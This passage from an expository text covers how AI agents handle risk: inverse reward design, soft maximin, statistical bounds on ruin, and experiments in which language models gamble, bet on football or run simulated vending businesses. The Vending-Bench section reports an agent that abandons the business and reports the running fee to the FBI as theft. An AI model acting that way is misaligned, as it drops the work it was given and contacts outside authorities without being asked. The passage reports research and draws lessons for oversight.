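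The short training time also matters. Milosevic and colleagues list the best results of existing algorithms after ten million steps. All eight are within the limit, and on every task where a new method met the limit after a million steps, the older result has a higher reward. The new methods therefore seem to learn faster on some tasks, but the comparison is no evidence that they end up safer. The researchers ran the comparison themselves, using settings for the rival methods from earlier publications.

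### Reading a written reward as evidence

The designer tells all these agents which events count as violations. If the designer has forgotten one, the theorems on proxies suggest that the agent may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 to make an agent cautious in such cases. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and assumes that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment.

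Let *w* be a possible true reward and *w̃* the written one. *V*_w(*w̃*) is what an agent that follows *w̃* in the training environment earns according to *w*. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good results, so by Bayes' rule,

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'}e^{\beta V_w(w')}}.$$

The sum covers the rewards that the designer might have written instead, and β measures how carefully the designer chose.

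Suppose a training map has a dirt path of six squares and a short cut across four squares of grass, and the true reward for each dirt square is −1. The designer's written reward sends the agent along the path. If the true reward for each grass square is −2.5, the path scores −6 and the short cut −10, so a designer with β = 1 would write such a reward 98 per cent of the time. If grass has the same true reward as dirt, the short cut scores −4 and the designer would write such a reward 12 per cent of the time. An agent that initially considered the two possibilities equally likely now assigns a probability of 89 per cent to the −2.5 reward for grass.

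The training map contains no lava, so the written reward would have worked equally well there no matter how bad lava is. Reading the reward therefore leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The agent then faces a new map with two routes. One has four squares of dirt and two of lava, and the other has twelve squares of dirt. The written reward doesn't cover lava, so an agent that takes it literally scores the lava route at −4 and the dirt route at −12, and walks into the lava. Suppose the agent instead considers −10, 0 and 10 equally plausible as the true value of a lava square. The lava route is then worth −24, −4 or 16, which still averages −4, so an agent that goes by the average still chooses it. To avoid the lava, the agent also has to plan for the worst plausible reward. It then scores the lava route at −24 and takes the dirt route.

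As with unknown utility functions, the worst case depends on how the candidates are scaled. Adding 100 to one candidate's score for every route would not change its preferences, but could stop it from ever being the worst case. The agent must therefore measure all candidates from a common reference point, such as the value of its behaviour in training.

In the experiment, the designer's map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps added lava. Agents that planned cautiously over the plausible rewards entered the lava far less often than agents that followed the written reward literally. These were small grid worlds with simple rewards, but the method also has two limits that a larger test would not remove. The agent has no reason to be uncertain about lava if its sensors cannot tell it from grass. It will also avoid any new terrain that its sensors can distinguish, even if that terrain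 is harmless or valuable, for the same reason that it avoids lava. In the firm's case, an agent trained without a regulator could become cautious about the licence only if its description of the world contained something that tracked the licence.

### Rising losses instead of a hard limit

Another alternative to a hard limit, soft maximin, protects whichever objective is doing worst without ignoring the others. In experiments from 2023, researchers gave an agent several objectives, transformed its score on each and added up the results. Their most successful transformation was

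$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0,\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The curve gives each additional unit of gain less weight and each additional unit of loss more. A gain of 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on another, but offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 about 194 million. The curve therefore acts almost like a limit for large losses. For losses, it is the exponential utility function with *R* = 1, so a designer who chooses whether to record money in thousands or millions also chooses a risk tolerance.

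The researchers compared soft maximin with a method that gives safety priority up to a threshold, using four small grid worlds. In each world, the agent received one signal for its task and another for its impact on the surroundings. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured what the designers really wanted. The table gives the average hidden score over 100 repetitions.

| Grid world | Soft maximin, in training | Threshold, in training | Soft maximin, after | Threshold, after |
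|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

Soft maximin made fewer serious mistakes while learning in three of the worlds. The threshold method sometimes stalled in those worlds because an agent that still explores at random can rate every way of finishing the task as too risky.

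The exception, Sokoban, is the environment most relevant to ruin. The agent can push a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. With the original rewards, the agent trained with soft maximin usually pushed the box into the corner. When the researchers made the impact signal ten times as strong, it never did. The threshold method also failed when they made that signal a hundred times weaker, so both methods need the signal to be scaled correctly.

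Soft maximin responds to large gains. In a test with food, drink and gold, the researchers made gold sixteen times as valuable. The soft maximin agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for an agent whose utility levelled off as gains increased.

However, the researchers applied the curve to the agent's estimate of the average total for each objective. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 therefore counts the same as a sure loss of 1. To guard against rare ruin, the agent would have to apply the curve to each possible outcome before averaging, as expected utility does.

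### How many clean runs are enough

The 300 clean years that supported a yearly chance of ruin below 1 per cent are one case of a general rule. If the chance of ruin in each run is *p*, the probability of *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*:

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of *n* independent simulation runs ends in ruin, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of ruin is about 3/*n*, so showing that the chance is under 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. If one run ends in ruin, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim needs about 4,700 runs. A firm that allows a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin across a thousand independent decisions can allow only about 0.001 per cent for each. Testing single decisions against that limit would take about 300,000 runs without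 ruin.

What counts as an independent run depends on the claim. Thousands of episodes with one trained agent can establish how often that agent fails, but not how often the training method produces a bad agent. Milosevic and colleagues trained five agents per method on each Safety Gymnasium task and three on each walking task. Even if all five are safe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next one is unsafe is 45 per cent, and with three it is 63 per cent. (The 3/*n* formula is too rough for such small numbers.) Training runs do differ; in a simplified version of the walking task, one of three AS-SAC agents never learned to walk with the 90-muscle body.

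Researchers can find rare failures sooner by simulating market crashes more often than they really happen and then giving those runs less weight. The accuracy of the result depends on how well they estimate the real frequency of crashes.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the simulation. Suppose one real year in twenty has conditions that the simulation lacks, and nobody knows how the agent would behave in them. After 3,000 runs without ruin, the yearly chance of ruin could still be as high as 5.1 per cent, and three million such runs would lower that only to 5.0 per cent.

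## Experiments in which language models manage money

The simulated robots learned their behaviour gradually through training, but a language model more often receives its objective as a few sentences in a prompt, without further training for the task. Several experiments have tested how well this works when the model manages money. In some of them, the right stake for the model's objective can be calculated with simple arithmetic, so researchers can compare it with the stake the model chose.

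### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave each of six models 100 dollars to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake with a 30 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, so each dollar staked lost 10 cents on average. Before each round, the model could stop and keep its balance. Anyone who is averse or indifferent to risk should stop before the first bet, so the right choice is clear without knowing *R*. Limited liability does not change this, because a player cannot stake more than it holds and so bears every loss in full.

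Each model played 1,600 games in which every stake was 10 dollars and another 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Total staked per game, fixed | Total staked per game, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
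| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

All six models are small, old or both, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. The effect had the same direction in every model.

Part of the difference comes from the betting rules. With stakes fixed at 10 dollars, a player with 100 dollars has to lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and the models played only two to nine rounds on average. A player who chooses the stake can lose everything in one bet. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with free stakes came from a single large first bet.

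Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test on three of the models, with the same maximum bet under two rules. One rule required the model to bet the maximum every round, and the other let it bet any amount up to the maximum. Averaged over the three models, letting the model choose its bet still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum from 10 to 70 dollars, even though the models chose bets below the maximum. The increase ranged from 7 to 45 percentage points.

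The results for Gemini with a maximum bet of 70 dollars are the easiest to interpret, because it placed bets in all 50 games under both rules. When it had to bet the maximum, it played 2.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 20 per cent of games. When it could choose the amount, it bet less per round but played 5.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games. The results for the GPT models are harder to interpret because they often placed no bets when the fixed amount was large. GPT-4o-mini played in only 36 per cent of games when each bet had to be 70 dollars.

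### Choosing a new stake after a loss

With free stakes, the model picks the stake, can change it after each result, and has a wider range of amounts to choose from. Lee and colleagues separated these freedoms by giving Llama 3.1 8B one more at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Rounds per game | Bet again after a first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stake is always $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 | 18% |
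| The model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | $37 | 1.9 | 45% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 | 100% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 15.1 | 100% |

Nearly all the increase came from letting the model choose a new stake each round. Raising the maximum stake to the entire starting balance made no clear difference. The model bet least per round under the rules that bankrupted it most often, and it lost because it kept playing. Sixteen bets of 31 dollars total about 490 dollars, with an expected loss of 49 dollars. With a fixed stake of 70 dollars, the model staked about 68 dollars per game, with an expected loss of 7 dollars.

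Gemma 2 9B responded in the same direction but less strongly. Its bankruptcy rate rose from 1 to 15 per cent when it could revise its stake.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as loss chasing, a gambler's attempt to win back earlier losses. When the models could vary their stakes, the bet as a share of the balance rose by 58 per cent on average after a single loss. Some of that rise occurs because the balance has shrunk. A player who loses 30 dollars out of 100 and then bets another 30 has raised the share from 30 to 43 per cent without changing the stake. The fixed 70-dollar rule also gives a player a reason to stop, because after one loss the next bet would take the remaining 30 dollars. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that letting these models vary their stakes causes bankruptcies, but weaker evidence about why.

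The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of loss chasing, since phrases about recovering losses became more common with free stakes in five of the six models. However, the researchers measured this by counting keywords and did not check the counts against human judgements.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside Llama and Gemma. They averaged each model's internal activity over rounds with unusually bold bets and subtracted the average for unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity raised its stakes, and removing it lowered them by about 4 per cent of the balance in Gemma and 5 per cent in Llama. A different internal pattern predicted how boldly the model would bet, but it explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in boldness on the slot machine, and adding it did not raise the stakes. A firm could therefore monitor a signal of risky betting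 and still be unable to reduce the risk by suppressing it.

### How much depends on the prompt

Lee and colleagues varied the prompt with five optional additions: a request to set its own target, a request to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. In the four models for which they report this comparison, the bankruptcy rate with free stakes rose from 11.5 per cent with no additions to 59 per cent with all five. The test with equal maximum bets used all five. Without the additions, two of its three models never went bankrupt under either rule. The wording of the prompt therefore accounts for much of the result, and the gap of 7 to 45 points was measured with an unusually suggestive prompt.

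Ignorance of the odds explains less. Only a quarter of the prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning, and under the others a few small bets could be a reasonable way to learn about the machine. But among prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points lower when both figures were given. With four additions, it was still 42 per cent even with both figures.

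Asking a model to maximise its final balance did not narrow the gap between fixed and free stakes, but telling it that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value did. With free stakes of up to 70 dollars, this information cut the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 per cent in Gemini, from 15 per cent to zero in Gemma, and from 82 to 47 per cent in Llama.

The same researchers found that having a model choose its own goal can make bankruptcy more likely. In a separate investment task, the model could leave with its money or choose among three gambles that lose money on average. The riskiest had a 10 per cent chance of paying nine times the stake, and the least risky had a 50 per cent chance of paying 1.8 times the stake. When models were prompted to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate nearly doubled, from about 19 to 36 per cent averaged over the six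 models. Prompting them to maximise their reward made no difference. The increase from setting a target was 24.5 percentage points in the four commercial models but only 2 points, which could be chance, in Llama and Gemma.

A target can make ruin likely even if the player sticks to it. Suppose a player starts with 100 dollars and continues until it has 200 or nothing. If the odds are against the player, its average final balance cannot exceed 100 dollars, so the chance of ruin is at least 50 per cent. The models did not always stick to their targets. Counting only targets they stated outright, they raised the target during play in 25 to 37 per cent of games. A firm that tells a system to set its own profit goal therefore leaves the firm's risk preference unstated and gives the system a reason to keep gambling.

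### A season of football bets

The best policy at the slot machine is known to be leaving. Real investment requires estimating unknown probabilities as well as choosing a policy. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the AI start-up General Reasoning, tested both skills by having models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the model received the bookmakers' odds, could build statistical models from past results and player data, and placed its bets. It received the results before the next matchday.

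The prompt asked for maximum long-term growth of the bankroll, the money available for betting. The reward for a matchday was the change in log wealth:

$$r_t=\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

where *W*ₜ is the bankroll at the start of day *t*. Over a season these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by initial wealth, so the Kelly stake maximises their expected value. A loss of 8 per cent costs 0.08, a loss of 98 per cent costs 3.9, and losing everything has an infinite cost. The tests used the reward only to score the models, however, so they cannot show what training on it would achieve.

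Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Forecast error above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
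| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

The last column uses log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong forecasts. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were worse than those implied by the bookmakers' odds.

The average return doesn't show how badly some models did on the stated objective. A single ruined run makes a model's average log reward minus infinity, so GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi, which each had at least one, would tie for last place.

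Small differences in the table mean little. The first version of the benchmark, which Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered, tested eight systems. According to AI Directory, Opus 4.6 did best in that version, losing an average of 11 per cent over three runs, ahead of GPT-5.4, which lost 13.6 per cent. With five runs the two swapped places, and Grady and colleagues find no significant difference between them. As with the simulated robots, five runs without ruin are weak evidence that the next run will avoid it. They are even weaker evidence about another season, because every run used the same matches. All five models date from early 2026 or before, so the results don't show how newer systems would do.

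Market conditions might explain the losses. Premier League odds are hard to beat, and the bookmakers' margin of 5.3 per cent costs a bettor without special knowledge about 5 pence for every pound staked. The models also lacked some information that the odds reflected, such as late injuries. Few bettors would profit under these conditions.

But a bettor can avoid most of the loss. Kelly's formula sets a stake of zero for a bettor with no edge, that is, one whose probability estimates are no better than those implied by the odds. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday but accepts a bet of one penny. The starting bankroll was 220 pounds (the researchers scale it to 100,000 for display), so a penny on each of 120 matchdays would lose at most about 0.5 per cent. One GPT-5.4 run came close to this policy, making penny bets on 60 per cent of matchdays after finding that its forecasts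 were slightly worse than the market's. Weak forecasting and an efficient market explain why the models made no profit, but the large losses came from staking much more than a penny on edges that did not exist.

Three human-designed strategies provide a rough comparison. A person with two years' experience of football models made 5.1 per cent from 39 bets, and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3 per cent. Both had a week to prepare. A statistical model from 1997 lost 15.4 per cent, which was less than three of the five language models lost. Each figure comes from one attempt at one season. By the first person's own probabilities, there was a 38 per cent chance that the 39 bets would lose money overall.

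### Knowing the Kelly rule without applying it

Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule in its reasoning. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for the rule but never used it to place bets. Grady and colleagues also count nine runs in which the model set its stakes without a principled method. GPT-5.4 discussed the rule at length but then bet simple percentages of its bankroll.

The most extreme gap between a model's staking rule and its actual bet occurred in a Kimi K2.5 run. The model had written a correct function that returned a quarter of the Kelly stake, but it never managed to run its betting program because it kept sending badly formatted commands. After about fifty of these, a malformed command placed 98 per cent of the bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton. The bet was about 114,000 pounds on a scale where the season starts with 100,000, so the run had been in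 profit. At even odds, the full Kelly rule would recommend such a stake only if the chance of winning were 99 per cent. The model never chose the bet as a gamble, so no utility function explains it.

Some other large stakes were deliberate. Another Kimi run staked everything on its last bet, against its own Kelly calculation. One Gemini run put 38 per cent of its bankroll into thirteen bets on the second matchday and never recovered. Some utility function might justify either choice, but log utility cannot justify staking everything on an uncertain result.

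A model can also apply the rule correctly and still bet far too much. Before the opening match, Opus 4.6 estimated that Burnley, a newly promoted team, had a 40.1 per cent chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds would return eight times the stake, so the net gain per pound was 7 and the Kelly share was

$$0.401-\frac{0.599}{7}=0.315.$$

The model bet about 17 pounds, a quarter of that share of 220 pounds. The odds implied a chance of only 12.5 per cent, at which the formula gives a stake of zero. This mistaken bet and two smaller bets on the match lost 13 per cent of the bankroll in one day.

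The model then blended its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds and almost broke even over the season. This correction is similar to pulling a noisy estimate towards a typical value. A better objective would not have prevented the original bet, because the error was in the probability estimate.

The prompt may have contributed to such mistakes. All the models could have encountered the season's results during training, so Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rule-based strategy and never intuition, on pain of losing their bankroll. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised that its estimate for a promoted team was implausible but bet on it anyway, reasoning that it should follow its statistical model. A safeguard against cheating could therefore have discouraged a sensible correction. (Remembered results would have helped the models, so they cannot explain the losses.)

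Further tests on Opus 4.6 suggest that explicit methods help more than general knowledge. Neither giving it over thirty research papers nor changing its software harness improved its results. Grady and colleagues had written a 52-point scoring guide with professional bettors, covering matters such as stake sizes and promoted teams. When they showed Opus 4.6 the guide, its score rose from 29.5 to 55 per cent of the available points and its average loss was 0.7 per cent. That average covers only three runs, but the improvement resembles the slot-machine result, where telling a model what to do worked better than asking it to maximise its balance.

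### Losing track of a business

An agent can mismanage money without taking large gambles. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with 500 dollars and paying a daily fee of 2 dollars. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Backlund and Petersson made the individual steps easy so that the difficulty would lie in keeping them up over months of simulated time.

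The strongest model in that early test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after a trivial misunderstanding. For example, an agent would read the delivery date in a supplier's email and try to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Instead of waiting a few hours, the agents treated the error as a crisis and rarely returned to running the business.

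In one Sonnet run, the model declared the business closed and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as theft. The account still held $476 of the original $500, which was the lowest final net worth in the model's five runs. The agent had stopped doing its job, which a manager who saw only that figure might mistake for caution. A lower risk tolerance would have made no difference.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. The day an agent stopped selling was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its memory filled up. In a test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. The models tested are now old, and Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year.

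*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger business. Each agent ran 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan and had to maximise its net assets, meaning cash plus unexpired stock at cost. Deliveries took three days, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that sets stock levels from the previous 30 days of sales and restocks weekly.

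| Operator | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation across runs | Shelf space in use | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% | 0.6% |
| Conventional program | 211 | – | 65% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% | 0.6% |

Four of the five models did worse than the program, though all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. An agent that did nothing would have finished with 25,600 yuan after paying rent on the machines. The newer agents could therefore run a profitable business for half a year, which the agents of early 2025 often could not. The two benchmarks differ too much for a comparison to show the size of the improvement. *AutoVend* also used only three runs per model, all in the same simulated world.

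The remaining failures were mostly in coordination. In one run, DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous visit, and added only four items. Kimi ordered 80 units of a product with no recent recorded sales, although 2,158 units were already in the warehouse. GLM tried to distribute more units than it had, corrected the error, and made the same mistake five days later. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such errors happen.

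Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the easiest model to mistake for a cautious operator because it wasted almost nothing. But its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days while suitable products sat in the warehouse. A risk-averse owner might buy less stock, but would have no reason to buy stock and then leave it in the warehouse.

A firm can distinguish a taste for risk from a loss of coherence by comparing an agent's actions with the agent's own plan. If the agent understands a gamble and takes it repeatedly, its objective or its attitude to risk needs correcting. If it writes a sensible staking rule and then bypasses it by accident, the firm needs better checks on how the agent carries out its plans. Asking the board for a more precise *R* would help only with the first problem. The slot-machine experiment suggests that some small models have a real tendency to keep gambling, the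 vending experiments mainly show failures of coordination, and KellyBench shows both.

### Which limits would have helped

Stating the right objective was not enough in any of these experiments, but limiting what a model could do made a large difference in some. The best evidence comes from the slot machine experiment, where the researchers changed the betting rules but kept the game the same. Preventing Llama from revising its stake nearly eliminated bankruptcy, while lowering the maximum bet from $100 to $70 did not help.

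In the investment task, by contrast, letting models choose their stakes mostly made games longer without sharply raising bankruptcy. The maximum stake mattered much more. When models had to bet the maximum every round, raising it from 10 to 70 dollars increased the bankruptcy rate from 6 to 47 per cent. A firm therefore cannot assume a limit that works in one task will work in another.

KellyBench did not test stake limits directly, but if its betting software had rejected any stake above 5 per cent of the bankroll, Kimi's accidental bet could have lost at most about 5,800 pounds instead of 114,000. In the most profitable Opus 4.6 run, the agent's own code limited stakes to a quarter of the Kelly share and at most 8 per cent of the bankroll. The agent had badly overestimated its edge because a data error produced a return of 9,858 per cent in its test on past seasons. The run still made a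 profit of 21.5 per cent. One lucky season could produce such a profit, but the small stakes kept the error from becoming ruinous.

An agent with a limit on each bet can still lose that amount again and again. Suppose the slot-machine player may lose at most 30 of its 100 dollars in total, and the software rejects any stake larger than the remaining allowance. Then neither one accidental bet nor a long series of small ones can cost more than 30 dollars. The software must enforce the rule because an agent may not use a limit in its own code, just as Kimi did not use its Kelly function.

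Tight limits also cost money when the system performs well. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program in all three of its *AutoVend* runs, by an average of about 98,000 yuan. A firm that made the model follow the program's rules would have given up that money, even though no run in this business came close to ruin.

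## Measuring risk preferences and training them into models

A loss limit in software caps what a system can lose, but the system still has to choose among the plans the limit allows. For the example firm, that choice is between A and B, and it depends on a risk tolerance *R* that nobody has measured. Someone has to get *R* from the owners and then get the system to act on it, and both steps are less reliable than the theory assumes.

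### Four ways to measure an attitude to risk

Economists often measure risk preferences with a list of lottery choices. The list in Charles Holt and Susan Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) has ten rows, each offering a choice between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both gambles and rises from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safe gamble in the first four rows and then switches, while a cautious person switches later. With the exponential utility function, a switch at the seventh row means *R* is between about $1.94 and $3.35.

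That range gives absurd results for larger sums. A person with an *R* of $3 would accept a sure $2.08 instead of a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and would accept the same $2.08 if the prize were $1 million. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments by up to ninety, people became more cautious with real money, though far less than a fixed *R* would imply. With hypothetical money, the size of the payments made little difference. So a measured *R* is a guide only to decisions about sums of roughly the same size as those in the questions.

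Questionnaires ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in areas such as health and finance. They are quick to complete, but we can't tell from a director's answer of 7 out of 10 whether the director thinks the firm should choose plan B.

Inferring risk preferences from past decisions avoids hypothetical questions, but those decisions also depend on beliefs. Suppose the firm once paid 5 to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing 40. The expected loss was 4, so the purchase suggests an *R* below about 82. But if the managers thought the chance was 15 per cent, the expected loss was 6, and even a risk-neutral owner would have bought the policy.

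For a company, a decision analyst can interview the directors and challenge inconsistent answers. Suppose they say they would be indifferent to a coin toss that wins 60 or loses 30, which implies an *R* of about 60. At that *R*, plan B is worth the same to them as a certain 4.8 a year. If they also say they wouldn't exchange plan B for less than a certain 7 a year, that implies an *R* of about 104. The analyst may never reconcile the two answers but can still recommend plan B, because it is the best plan for every *R* from 60 to 104.

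The questions also have to avoid gambles that could cause ruin. If a firm has a reserve of 50, its director may refuse a coin toss that wins 120 or loses 60 only because losing would close the firm. We can learn little from that refusal about how the director would treat smaller risks.

### How far the methods agree

Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed these methods and concluded that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. Two large studies from 2017 describe the same problems in more detail.

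In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people six behavioural tests. Results differed between tests on how much risk each person would accept, and even on which people were bolder than others, partly because people used different strategies in different tests. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a risk preference when asked for one. Philosophers raise the same possibility about a board with no settled view.

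In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues used 39 measures on 1,507 adults and retested 109 of them six months later. Questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with behaviour in the tests. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, someone in the bolder half by one measure would be in the bolder half by the other 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

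However, Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from the questionnaires that was mostly absent from the tests. This factor was stable over the six months and was related to real risky activities such as smoking. The questionnaires can therefore rank people reliably, but only the lottery tests produce a usable value for *R*, and that value is unreliable. Both studies concern individuals, so they don't show whether a board would give the same answer twice.

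### Whose attitude the system should have

Even if a user's attitude to risk could be measured perfectly, it would still be an open question whether the system should copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two models. In the first, the system is a proxy agent that represents its user and should replicate the user's attitude to risk. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for achieving good outcomes, so its developers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within narrow limits. Human agents differ in a similar way, since a personal assistant works out terms with the client, while a lawyer also follows the profession's standards, whatever the client would like. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the right arrangement depends on factors such as the stakes and the effects on third parties.

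Paté-Cornell is closer to the proxy view. She describes a patient whose scan was slightly unclear even after a negative biopsy. An AI system recommended a surgical test, apparently because its makers had set it to be cautious on behalf of the general population. The patient was less risk-averse than that, declined, and was still free of cancer twenty-five years later. One good outcome doesn't prove that the patient chose well, and the disagreement was only partly about risk, because she also knew more about her own health than the system did. She could not have told from the recommendation how much each difference contributed. Paté-Cornell therefore asks that the risk attitude encoded in a system be accessible and adjustable, and that the decision-maker's own attitude be known.

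Her example of a self-driving car shows a problem with this view. A dashboard knob might let the passenger set the car's risk aversion, but it would be unclear who was liable for an accident at a low setting. The case for limiting the knob is even stronger because a low setting also endangers pedestrians, who never agreed to it. The same reasoning applies to an owner with an *R* of 300 who would choose plan C, if ruin would also hurt staff or creditors.

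Developers have their own reasons to set limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless systems expose developers to legal and reputational liability, and may cause harm for which nobody can be held accountable. The two models can also be combined. A developer, board or regulator can set the limit on ruin, and the owners' *R* can then determine the choice among the remaining plans.

### Attitudes that models already have

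A language model has risk preferences even if nobody deliberately trained it to have them. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng tested 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. If a firm relies on a vendor's model, an update that has nothing to do with money may therefore change the model's risk preferences.

The simplest way to adjust a model's risk attitude is to describe it in the prompt. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues, found that models made reasonable choices for a person described in the prompt when the decision was simple, but did worse as it became more complex. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, from 2025, compared prompting with further training. Prompts largely failed to keep a model to a target utility function on new problems, but training shifted its choices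 more durably.

Training usually fixes one attitude toward risk, which would not give Paté-Cornell the access she wants. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the desired risk level as an input, so a user can change it without retraining, even to a level not used in training. This is close to the knob in the car. However, the paper compares its approach with methods that make rare harmful answers less likely, so it is not evidence about investments.

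### Training on small gambles, testing on enormous ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Their target was the exponential utility function with an *R* of $100. An agent with this utility function prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because it values the coin toss at $38. It would still take a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

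They tried several methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked answers to questions. Tie training replaces some of those questions with ones where two or three options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, as the slot-machine researchers did with Llama and Gemma.

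| Method | Safe choice at the largest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly lower figures for the first three methods (65, 67 and 46 per cent), but the broad pattern is the same. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found the reverse, with preference optimisation consistently outperforming fine-tuning. The two papers use different tests and target utilities, so a firm can't rely on either ranking without trying both methods on its own decisions.

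The jump in stakes is also less demanding than 98 orders of magnitude suggests. One medium-stakes question tells the model that it has $70,000 in the bank and offers two gambles:

- an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing $70,000
- a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000 and a 22 per cent chance of losing $70,000

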